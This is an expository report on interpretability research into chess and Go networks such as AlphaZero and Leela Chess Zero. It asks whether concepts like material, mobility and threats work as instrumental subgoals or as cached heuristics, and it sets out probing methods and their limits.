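# Instrumental subgoals inside game-playing neural networks

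## What would count as a subgoal inside a game-playing network

An instrumental subgoal is a state that an agent pursues because it expects that state to help it reach a further goal, and that it drops when the state does not help. Programs that learn chess and Go by playing against themselves are convenient places to look for such subgoals because their designers give them a single goal, winning, and players of both games have many terms for useful intermediate states, such as having more pieces than the opponent, having more moves available, or having no unanswered threats. The programs play as if they were pursuing all of these states. Researchers can test whether anything inside the programs corresponds to that description, and this is unusually tractable because they can read every number the network computes. The question also matters outside games because, according to the instrumental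 convergence argument in AI safety, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate states.

In one chess position, Black's king stands in the corner behind two of its own pawns, with a black rook close by and White's queen and knight near the king. White can keep the queen, the most valuable piece on the board, and play on, or give it up to force a win. In the second case, White moves the queen right beside the king, giving check. The knight guards that square, so the king cannot take the queen and the rook must. The rook now fills the only square the king could have fled to. The knight then gives checkmate from a square that no black piece covers. Chess players call this a smothered mate.

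If White was keeping the queen only because queens help to win, that reason no longer applies. A subgoal of keeping material should therefore give way here, but a heuristic may not. In this report, a heuristic is a learned rule that favours some feature of a position because the feature usually went with winning in training, without checking whether it helps in the current position. Such a rule would still count the loss of the queen against the winning move.

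Moves alone, however, cannot show whether keeping the queen is a subgoal or the network has a fixed penalty for losing it. A network with a fixed penalty might still give up its queen, as it would if keeping the queen were a subgoal, because another part of the network added a bonus for mate large enough to outweigh the penalty without removing it.

### How an AlphaZero-style system learns

Most of the networks discussed here descend from DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as a neural network that evaluates a position in one pass, combined with a search that uses those evaluations to explore how the game might continue.

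The position enters the network as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Twelve of them mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. Others record repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. AlphaZero also feeds in the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119 grids. A program could easily count pieces from this input, but nothing in it marks a queen as worth more than a pawn.

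The stack then passes through a series of layers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a version with 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board. These numbers are the network's activations, and nearly all the research on its inner workings uses them. The last layer feeds into a policy head, which produces a probability for each legal move, and a value head, which produces a single number, v. This number estimates the result of the game on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

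Before each move in training, Monte Carlo tree search runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play. At every step it favours moves that the search has seldom tried, moves to which the policy head gave a high probability, and moves that have so far led to positions with a high value estimate. The share of visits that each candidate move received then forms a new probability distribution, π. This distribution is usually better than the policy head's own because the search looks several moves ahead.

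AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules declare a result, z. It then adjusts its parameters, θ, to reduce the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the value head's estimate and the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy head's probabilities, **p**, match the search's visit shares. The third discourages large parameters. Suppose the search spent 90% of its visits on the queen sacrifice, but the policy head gave the move a probability of 5%. That move alone contributes about 2.7 to the loss. If the policy head had given it 90%, the contribution would have been about 0.09. If White went on to win and the value head had estimated 0.2, the first term adds another 0.64. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, and the updated network plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues repeated this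 process for 700,000 steps and 44 million games, starting from random play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, then among the strongest conventional engines, after about four hours.

No term in the loss refers to material, mobility or threats. Silver and colleagues list all the game knowledge they built in, which is little more than the rules, the grid shape of the board and a cap on game length. The item closest to mobility is a constant for the typical number of legal moves in each game, which scales the random noise that makes the search explore but does not reward having more moves. If the trained network tracks or favors material or mobility, it learned to do so because this helped it predict game results and the search's visit counts.

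The loss does not determine how the network makes those predictions. The network could raise the probability of the queen sacrifice by computing the rook's forced capture and the knight's reply, or by storing the pattern of a cornered king with a queen and knight nearby and giving queen checks a high score in it. Both reduce the loss. There is some pressure towards the first method because the policy head's target comes from a search, and McGrath and colleagues point out that matching this target indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves. But the search relies on the value head at the end of every line. If the value head overrates queens, the visit counts will tend to overrate them too, and the policy head will learn from those counts.

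The chess studies use AlphaZero, which DeepMind has not released, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained the same way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word. The Go studies mostly use Leela Zero and KataGo, both open programs that also learn from self-play. KataGo's network is also trained to predict which player will own each point of the board when the game ends, so its training signal is more detailed than the loss above.

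Most of these studies switch off the search and examine the network alone. The search tries out future moves by design, so a queen sacrifice that it finds reveals little about what the network computes. The network also plays well without search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's policy head alone as a bot on the chess site Lichess, it reached ratings between roughly 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the time control. The dispute is over what the network computes in a single pass through its layers to play this well.

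### Material, mobility, threats and their counterparts in Go

A concept, for present purposes, is any property of a position that a program can calculate from the board. Chess players use words such as "mobility" loosely, so researchers needed exact versions, and they mostly took them from Stockfish 8. This engine scores a position with a formula that people wrote by hand. The formula turns the position into a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. McGrath and colleagues summarise the parts that matter most here:

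| Concept | What Stockfish 8 counts |
|---|---|
| Material | A preset value for every piece, which changes between the middlegame and the endgame |
| Mobility | The squares that a side's pieces attack |
| Threats | Pieces open to capture, pawns that can safely advance to attack a more valuable piece, rooks that bear on a piece through another one, and similar patterns |
| King safety | The number and type of enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, the strength of its pawn shelter, and a penalty when the king's side of the board has no pawns |

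Stockfish computes each quantity for White and for Black and takes the difference. Defining the quantities involves a fair amount of judgement. For example, *Giraffe* (2015) describes a somewhat earlier version of the engine in which a bishop gets no mobility credit for squares that enemy pawns control, and a queen gets none for squares that enemy bishops, knights or rooks control. McGrath and colleagues also use simpler concepts of their own. One is the beginner's count of material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Another is whether the opponent could give mate in one move if it were their turn.

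The choice of Stockfish 8 is admittedly arbitrary, since another engine or a grandmaster would weigh the features of a position differently. The threats score in particular combines whether a piece is under attack with a judgment about how much the attack matters. A network could represent every attack on the board and still weight them differently than Stockfish does.

Stockfish 8 is also useful because its source code separates the formula that values features from the search that works out consequences. The formula is a pure heuristic. The queen's weight depends only on the phase of the game, so after the rook captures the queen in the smothered mate, the formula rates White's position as terrible. Stockfish still plays the sacrifice because its search finds the mate one move later. A neural network running without search has no such separation. If it both values features and works out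 consequences, the two processes are mixed together in the same layers.

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's formula. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, the game proved so subtle that nobody found successful heuristics for it, and programs had to learn their knowledge from game records or self-play. Researchers who study Go networks must therefore define their own concepts, and a few terms recur. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. A *group* is a set of stones of one colour connected along the lines. A *liberty* is an empty point next to a group. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, the simplest kind of threat in Go, and the opponent can capture it on the next move. *Life and death* is the question of whether the opponent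 can capture a group at all. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is normally alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A dead group is one that its owner can't save even by moving first.

### Information, heuristics and subgoals

Philosophers discussed this kind of case well before neural networks played good chess. Daniel Dennett quoted a chess program's designer as saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark described the rival's play well, but nothing in the program corresponded to that thought. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider moves with its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If the scoring rule rewards aggression, few opening moves with lesser pieces will score well enough, and the queen will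 come out early even though the program has no instruction to bring it out. The cause might also lie outside the program, which might try to control the centre but do it badly. Strong opponents would then exploit this until only the queen could protect its knights, in which case, Cummins observes, the goal is really the opponent's.

Both explanations apply to networks. A network whose pieces always seem to have plenty of moves may contain no quantity that represents mobility. The moves that win games may just tend to leave pieces with room.

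Cummins draws another distinction very close to the one needed here. Someone with a broken appliance wants it to start and believes that it won't start unless it is plugged in, and from these derives the subgoal of finding out whether it is plugged in. An expert repairer just follows the rule of checking the plug when an appliance doesn't start. The two behave alike most of the time, but the first has to reason and so is slower, and they make different mistakes. Similarly, one chess player might protect the queen because it is needed to win this game, while another follows a rule to protect queens. In the smothered mate, where sacrificing the queen forces checkmate, the first player should give it up and the second should protect it.

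We therefore need to distinguish three things, the weakest of which is encoded information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects it to the old philosophical idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. A network's activations may carry information about mobility in this sense even if no later layer uses it. For that reason, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, set out in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require the system to use the information to perform its task.

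A heuristic, in which the network detects a feature and counts it for or against a move, meets that requirement. A cached value is closely related. It is the value of a feature that training stored in the weights, so the network does not recompute it from the feature's consequences. The term comes from the study of habit. *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, contrasts habitual control, which retrieves stored action values from memory, with goal-directed control, which uses an internal model to relate actions to the states they will bring about.

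A subgoal belongs to the second kind of control. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that it helps. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep its queen in order to win should stop wanting to keep it once it finds a win that requires giving up the queen.

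Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that subgoals are often defined more loosely in reinforcement learning models, as any state with a high expected reward. By that definition AlphaZero has subgoals, since its value head gives high scores to many positions in which nobody has won yet. But the definition doesn't distinguish between a score that the network worked out from what will follow and one that it merely stored, and the question here depends entirely on that distinction.

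Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits in animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The experimenters then let them drink their fill for 45 minutes and measured how often they pressed the lever when it delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one, because they had been pressing to get that drink and no longer wanted it. If they had been pressing out of habit, they would have pressed just as often in both cases.

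The smothered mate devalues the queen roughly as the free drink devalued the reward. But the mouse can hardly fail to notice that it is full, whereas the network has to work out from the board that the queen has become expendable. If the network keeps the queen, it may have a stored preference for material, or it may only have missed the mate. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in habit research, where goal-directed actions can pass for habits if an experiment fails to devalue the outcome properly. A fair version of the experiment for a chess network therefore needs independent evidence that the network had found the winning line.

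### Four tests

These distinctions suggest four tests for whether a concept such as material is an instrumental subgoal of a network. The tests are specific to this report and are not an established standard in the field.

1. The concept is encoded. An observer can recover it from the network's activations, and preferably more easily than from the raw board.
2. The network uses it. Changing the encoded concept changes the move probabilities or the value estimate.
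3. Its weight depends on whether it serves winning. The concept counts for a lot where it helps to win and for little or nothing where it does not.
4. The network chooses present moves as steps towards it. The computation that selects a move now involves a later state in which the concept holds, and it favours the move because the move leads there.

The simplest heuristics, such as a fixed bonus for each piece, pass the first two and fail the third. The third is harder to apply to more elaborate heuristics. For example, training could produce a rule that gives material less weight whenever the enemy king is exposed. A network using this rule would give up the queen in most smothered mates without calculating any of them. Comparing positions that look alike but differ in whether the sacrifice works would expose the rule. If a black bishop is added that covers the square from which the knight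 gives mate, the sacrifice simply loses a queen. A subgoal should then regain its full weight at once, whereas the bishop would probably barely affect the output of a rule based on king exposure.

The fourth test is the most demanding, and evidence for it can wrongly suggest that a network has a subgoal. A network may compute future moves, an ability known as look-ahead, without having a subgoal of keeping material. It could calculate the queen check, the capture and the knight's mate as one sequence without valuing anything along the way for its usefulness. Look-ahead counts as evidence of a subgoal only if the concept in question holds in the later state that guides the present move.

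### What each method can establish

Researchers have four main tools for this work. The first is the linear probe, a simple regression trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, which bears only on the first test. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, adds that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. McGrath and colleagues say the main limitation is that a probe measures correlation. It may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept, and it cannot show whether the network uses that information.

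Activation patching tests whether the network uses a representation. The experimenter runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one piece removed, then replaces some activations in the first run with those from the second. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the network's output depended on those activations, which is evidence that the second test is met. The result also bears on the fourth test when those activations belong to a square that comes into play only later in the line.

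Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. Following earlier work on Leela, Sandmann and colleagues zero a single link that carries information about a later move's square to the square of the first move. If the probability of the right move drops, the network relied on that link. Like patching, this is relevant to the second test, or to the fourth if the link carries information about the future.

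In steering, an experimenter adds a direction to the network's activations, such as one for "more king safety", and records how the moves change. This directly tests whether the network uses the concept. Steering across many positions can also give some evidence on the third test, because the experimenter can compare how strongly the same direction affects moves between positions where the concept helps to win and positions where it doesn't.

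McGrath and colleagues raise a difficulty that all three interventions share. Chess concepts are entangled, so changing one can change others. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen away from a threat puts the king in check. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output then may not mean much. A large effect from an intervention is most convincing when a similar change in an unrelated direction, or at an unrelated square, has little effect.

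## Linear probes for material, mobility and threats in chess networks

The easiest of the four tests checks whether a network encodes a concept at all. McGrath and colleagues ran it on AlphaZero for 209 concepts. They took 93 from Stockfish 8's formula, which scores each feature separately for the two sides and for different phases of the game, and programmed the other 116 themselves. They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, calculated the concepts and the network's activations for every position, and removed duplicates. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so a probe's score cannot change just because the network has begun to play a different kind of game.

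### How the probes work

Each probe is a weighted sum. If **a** stands for the 16,384 activations that a layer produces for a position, the probe predicts the concept's value as

g(**a**) = **w** · **a** + b

where **w** holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens mate, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

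average of (g(**a**ₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

over up to 100,000 positions, where cₙ is the concept's true value in position n. The second term is a penalty on the size of the weights. With more than 16,000 weights to adjust, a probe could otherwise fit accidents of its training data, and the penalty drives most of the weights to zero. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps.

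They then scored the probes on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(cₙ − g(**a**ₙ))² / Σ(cₙ − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the concept's typical distance from its average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that gets 90% of positions right scores 0.8.

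One control trained the same kind of probe on the raw input instead of on a layer. The other trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, which would succeed only if the activations were so rich that a probe could fit anything to them. The input control is more important because every layer is a fixed function of the board, so no layer can hold information about a concept that the board lacks. A probe can show only that the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can read.

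The beginner's count of material is a weighted sum of the input, with 9 points for each square that holds one's own queen, minus 9 for each that holds an opposing queen, and so on. Mobility cannot be calculated this way, because the number of squares a bishop attacks depends on what stands along its diagonals, and a weighted sum of the input cannot make one piece's contribution depend on where another piece is. A high probe score for mobility in a later layer is therefore evidence of computation, whereas a high score for material could come from information the layer simply carried over from the input.

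### What became readable in AlphaZero

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to recover, with r² above 0.75 from layer 10 and 64,000 training steps onward. The r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, it began to rise at around 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues count king safety, threats and mobility among the subtler concepts that emerged at about this time. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

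Concepts that involve attacks became easier for probes to detect over the first several layers, partly because of the architecture. Each convolution, the basic operation of AlphaZero's layers, combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information travels only a square or two further with each layer. The network therefore needs several layers to work out a bishop's line across the whole board. In the earliest layers, a probe can detect a possible capture of the queen only when the capturing piece is close to it.

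Linear probes never predicted Stockfish's overall threats score as well as the total score's prominence might suggest. One possible reason is that AlphaZero weighs threats differently from Stockfish. Another is the penalty on the probe's weights. Suppose that 64 activations mark the square of any queen that is open to capture. Together they contain all the information needed, but a probe penalized for using many weights will place them only on the squares where queens are most often captured, and will miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is at least partly responsible, since the probes did well on narrower questions, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen.

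One of these narrower concepts is whether the opponent threatens mate in one move, and its score rose throughout the network. Calculating whether such a threat exists requires finding an opposing move that gives check, then verifying that the king has no safe square and that nothing can capture the checking piece or block its path. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead for both sides, instead of leaving all such work to the search. They connect this with the policy head's training target.

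A network could produce the same probe result by storing enough mating patterns, without trying out the opponent's moves. A mate threat is a fact about the current position, and many mates follow familiar patterns, such as a protected queen landing next to a cornered king. The training target may not be essential either. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network that has no policy head. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared this network's evaluations with those of the old formula in positions where the two disagreed about which side was clearly better. The network generally evaluated forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote more accurately, including some threats that take several moves to carry out, and it did this without search.

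McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The formula counts a queen at full value until it is captured, because Stockfish's search follows an exchange to its end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture in advance. They trained the probe only to reproduce the formula, so its higher scores for White most likely came from activations that reflect the coming capture. They found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, but they think such instructive errors are probably the exception.

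This suggests that the network represents material as more than a count of pieces, giving a queen less value when she is about to be captured. But a stored rule that discounts any queen under attack would have the same effect. In the smothered mate, such a rule would count against White, even though the capture of White's queen makes the checkmate possible.

### Why some concepts fade in later layers

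In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, linear probes predicted three of Stockfish's scores best at an early layer and much less accurately at later ones. The scores were threats, material, and imbalance, which rewards particular combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops. McGrath and colleagues read this as a sign that the network uses the three as intermediate calculations. For example, the numbers of attackers and defenders of a knight are needed to work out whether it will be captured, but not once a later layer has the answer. The network's structure lends this reading some support, because each layer adds to a copy of the previous layer's activations. Information therefore tends to persist unless later layers overwrite it or mix it with something else.

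The other possibility they raise is that the information is still there, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) show that this can happen. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it. At each stage of training, they probed the 32 numbers for whether White had a queen. After a while the linear probe's accuracy started to fall, even though the rebuilt position showed the queen more and more reliably. The network rebuilt the position from the 32 numbers alone, so the information had to be in them. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend much better.

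The result for material may also have a simpler explanation. Stockfish's material score became harder to read in deeper layers, but the difference between the two sides in the beginner's count became easier to read. Stockfish's score includes adjustments for the position that that count leaves out, so AlphaZero may represent the material balance throughout the network and diverge from Stockfish only on the adjustments. McGrath and colleagues make a similar suggestion about imbalance. Observers of AlphaZero's games had already thought that it evaluated imbalance differently from Stockfish.

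Two processes could make threats and material fade from later layers, and the difference matters for the question of subgoals. The later layers may convert these quantities into predictions about how the game will continue, in which case the network is working out what they are worth in the current position. Or they may combine them into one overall score with fixed weights, which is a heuristic. A linear probe cannot distinguish the two processes.

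Fading also occurs in a very different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares from which the opponent cannot easily drive a knight away. Probe accuracy fell from about 70% to 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, and 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the layers responsible for the network's strength drift towards "alien representations".

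Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts. That conclusion seems too strong, because the probes were trained only on ordinary chess and may themselves be the reason accuracy fell. The data were also limited, with 1,500 labelled positions from ordinary chess and 240 from Chess960, and the six concepts tested do not include material, mobility or threats. In AlphaZero, at least, not all human concepts fade in deeper layers, since mate threats become easier to read there.

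### A readable concept may matter little

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a probe's accuracy measures how much a concept matters to the network. They trained one copy of Stockfish's network on a full set of positions and six more on reduced sets, each lacking every position that showed a particular concept. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the network trained on the full set. They took the loss of strength, in Elo points, as the measure of the missing concept's importance.

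| Positions removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the last concept expecting it to be irrelevant, and its small effect could be due to chance. The accuracy of a linear probe on the full network correlated with importance at 0.69, which they call moderate. With only six concepts, that is not strong evidence of a relationship. The individual results are more informative. Probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights almost equally well, but losing the pair of bishops reduced playing strength about twice as much as losing the pair of knights.

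Pálsson and Björnsson got better results with a more laborious measure, which compares how well a probe reads a concept from the full network and from one trained without positions containing that concept. The difference correlated with importance at 0.83 when the probes were linear and 0.92 when they were small neural networks. This measure requires retraining the network for every concept, which is rarely practical, and removing positions may also deprive the network of other things that tend to occur in them. Still, the networks' evaluations mostly changed as expected. The network trained without positions in which only one side had a queen valued the queen at about half a pawn less. It apparently could not derive the queen's full value from everything else it had learned about chess, which suggests that at least part of that value is cached.

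Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In 2023, Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish's network at the input and after its first layer. Every concept became more readable after that layer, and material was well represented in all phases of the game, but king safety and threats scored poorly. Yet the same network recognised forks and mating attacks better than Stockfish's handwritten formula did. It probably judges such dangers differently from the formula, while the probes tested for the formula's definitions. The researchers also measured how much each concept contributes to explaining the network's evaluation, averaged over all combinations with the other concepts. Material contributed 0.41 on the r² scale, mobility 0.02 and threats 0.004. Threats contributed only 0.012 even for the handwritten formula, which counts them explicitly, so a small contribution does not show that a network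 ignores threats.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a network can encode a concept without acting on it. In *Playing Dumb*, they studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The rating is an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert in the same position. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones, and probed it for 172 concepts, including threats to individual pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. Yet at ratings too low for Maia-2 to find the best move, about 94% of its moves failed to address the concept in question, for instance by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

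Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%, so the activations already contained the information needed for the better move. Maia-2 is a special case because its training rewards reproducing beginners' mistakes, whereas AlphaZero's training does not reward overlooking a threat. But no one could have told from the probe scores alone which setting answers threats and which leaves pieces to be captured.

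### Why a successful probe passes only the first test

Maia-2 shows that a network can pass the first test without passing the second. A high probe score may not always establish the first, either. A probe for mate threats may be detecting something that usually accompanies them, such as many enemy pieces near an exposed king. Scoring the probe on new positions does not remove this doubt, because the two usually occur together there as well. A harder test would pair positions that have the same attackers around the king but differ in whether there is a mate.

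A probe may also succeed because of information in the network's input rather than anything the network learned. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson notes that probes often do remarkably well on untrained networks. Convolutional networks such as AlphaZero are especially prone to this because they preserve the layout of their input. A more powerful probe makes the problem worse. AlphaZero has to carry the positions of the pieces through to its last layer to assign probabilities to legal moves, and a powerful enough probe could calculate mobility from those positions itself. A simple probe avoids this but misses information encoded in more complicated forms, as the experiment with the compressed chess positions showed. Researchers have not agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

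A natural way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept in a position and see whether the output changes. But changing one chess concept can change others, as McGrath and colleagues' example of a queen shielding its king shows. Suppose the queen is blocking a rook that can capture it, and an experimenter wants to remove only the threat to the queen. Moving the queen exposes the king. Removing the rook changes the material balance by five points and alters both sides' mobility. Placing a pawn between the queen and the rook adds material and blocks lines. If the network's evaluation then changes, any of these side effects could be the reason.

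Editing the activations that a probe has identified, without changing the board, risks producing a state that no real position would, but it also has other problems. Pálsson reviews work on other networks in which researchers used probes to delete a concept. Some of the concept survived, and in some cases the deletion destroyed other information that the network needed, because the probe had relied partly on features that were only correlated with the concept.

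### What the trends with depth and training add

A reasonable reply to some of these doubts is that McGrath and colleagues' case depends less on any single probe score than on how the scores change. They used the same positions and probing procedure at every layer and every stage of training. If Stockfish's total score were readable only because the board contains the information, probes would do about as well at the first layer as at the tenth. If the architecture alone were responsible, they would do as well at the start of training as at 64,000 steps. The probe scores differ in both comparisons, and those differences have to come from what the network learned to compute.

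By this argument, mate threats and possible queen captures, or something closely tied to them, pass the first test. The case for mobility is similar but less detailed. For the beginner's count of material, which a weighted sum of the input gives exactly, the trend instead shows that the network stores the balance between the two sides more compactly with depth and training. This is still informative, because nothing in training would favor gathering hundreds of separate facts about pieces into a few activations unless doing so helped to predict results or moves.

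The timing supports the same conclusion. Shortly before probes could read many of the concepts, the policy head still spread its probability almost evenly over the possible opening moves. Black's four best-known replies to White's king's pawn opening together received 20% of the probability, as expected by chance. By 60,000 steps they received about 80%. The network may have played better because it had begun to compute threats, mobility and other concepts, but training changes every part of the network at once, so both could have improved without one depending on the other.

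The build-up of a quantity over 20 layers is arguably also evidence that the network uses it, since a network is unlikely to develop that much computation for something it doesn't use. However, the useful quantity may be a related one that the probe was not trained to find. For example, a network might calculate which squares each king can safely reach because this helps to predict who will win. Detecting a mate threat requires much of the same calculation, so a probe could read off the threat with high accuracy even if no later layer treats it as a threat to be answered.

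## How material and mobility gain value in a network trained only to win

Probes detect concepts in a network's middle layers, where it is hard to tell whether later computation depends on them. The value head is more direct to study because its output is a single number, v, which estimates who is winning. If v tends to rise with material, then material, or something closely tied to it, affects that estimate.

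### How winning gives a piece its value

When the network cannot tell a set of positions apart, it minimises the value head's part of the loss, (z − v)², by estimating their average result. Suppose that at some stage of training, players who are a rook ahead and otherwise level win 80% of their games, draw 15% and lose 5%. With a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, their average result is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so training pushes the estimate for such positions towards 0.75. If the extra rook made no difference, the average would be 0 and the rook would gain no weight. Mobility, king safety and anything else that accompanies winning gain value in the same way.

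The rook's value is therefore instrumental in origin. It also depends on the players' skill. Players who cannot yet convert an extra rook into a win will win fewer of these games, so the network will learn a lower value for the rook.

The network may value a rook without working out what it is good for in each position. KnightCap, an older chess program, scored positions with a weighted formula and adjusted the weights by playing on the internet. *Learning to Play Chess* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) reports that KnightCap started with every weight except the piece values at zero, and rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. The paper adds that Beal and Smith (1997) had used self-play to learn the weights of a formula that counted only material. A weight learned this way for rooks is a cached value. It is a constant that exists because rooks helped to win past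 games, and the formula applies it in every position, including those where the rook is useless.

AlphaZero's training could even make a cached value self-confirming. In 80% of the self-play games, McGrath and colleagues had a player resign once its expected score fell to 5% or less, which corresponds to a v of −0.9. A network that wrongly treated the loss of a queen as hopeless might resign after a sound sacrifice and then be trained on the recorded loss. The search would usually prevent this by finding a quick mate if there was one, but it might miss compensation that takes 30 moves to have an effect. The other 20% of games were played to the end, so they could correct such errors.

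### Material first, mobility later

McGrath and colleagues measured how AlphaZero's value estimate depends on human concepts by fitting a simple formula to it:

v̂ = tanh(**w** · **c** + b)

Here **c** lists the values of the concepts in a position, **w** gives each concept a weight, and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and +1, as the last step of the value head does. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the average of |v̂ − v| over positions from the human games used for the probes. They used the absolute difference because squaring it made the piece weights systematically too low. They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved throughout training.

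In one set of fits, **c** contained only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights settled close to the conventional piece values by about 128,000 training steps.

As an invented example, suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2, a knight 0.6, a bishop 0.65, a rook 1.0 and a queen 1.9, with b = 0. The pieces are then worth 1, 3, 3.25, 5 and 9.5 pawns.

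| White's advantage in pieces | Sum | Predicted result, v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A knight for a pawn | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.38 |
| A rook | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| A queen | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| A queen and a rook | 2.9 | 0.99 |
| Minus a queen | −1.9 | −0.96 |

The last row describes White's position in the smothered mate after the rook takes the queen, if material was level beforehand. This formula, like Stockfish's, gives a badly wrong evaluation of the position.

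The table also shows how the third test can mislead. That test checks whether a concept's weight depends on whether the concept serves winning. An extra rook raises the prediction by 0.76 in a level position but by only about 0.04 when White is already a queen ahead, even though the weight on material is the same in both cases. A network that gives away a rook when it is winning easily therefore has not necessarily computed that it can do without the rook.

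McGrath and colleagues also fitted the formula to six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are comparable. Material began to receive weight at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so from about 32,000 steps, around when probes could first detect many of these concepts. The weight on space, which rewards control of territory, rose late and stayed low. Imbalance received a negative weight close to zero.

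McGrath and colleagues find it plausible that a network should learn the basic value of material before it learns that mobility is an advantage. One reason might be that mobile pieces often help by winning other pieces, which is of little use to a player that cannot yet turn extra pieces into a win. In that case, mobility would be valuable partly because it helps win material, which is valuable because it helps win the game.

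Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, came to a similar conclusion before seeing the measurements, by looking at random samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version at 16,000 training steps valued pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges, whereas the version at 32,000 valued them well. The 64,000-step version made long-term sacrifices for attacks that the 32,000-step version underestimated. The 128,000-step version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted the sacrificed material, defended and won.

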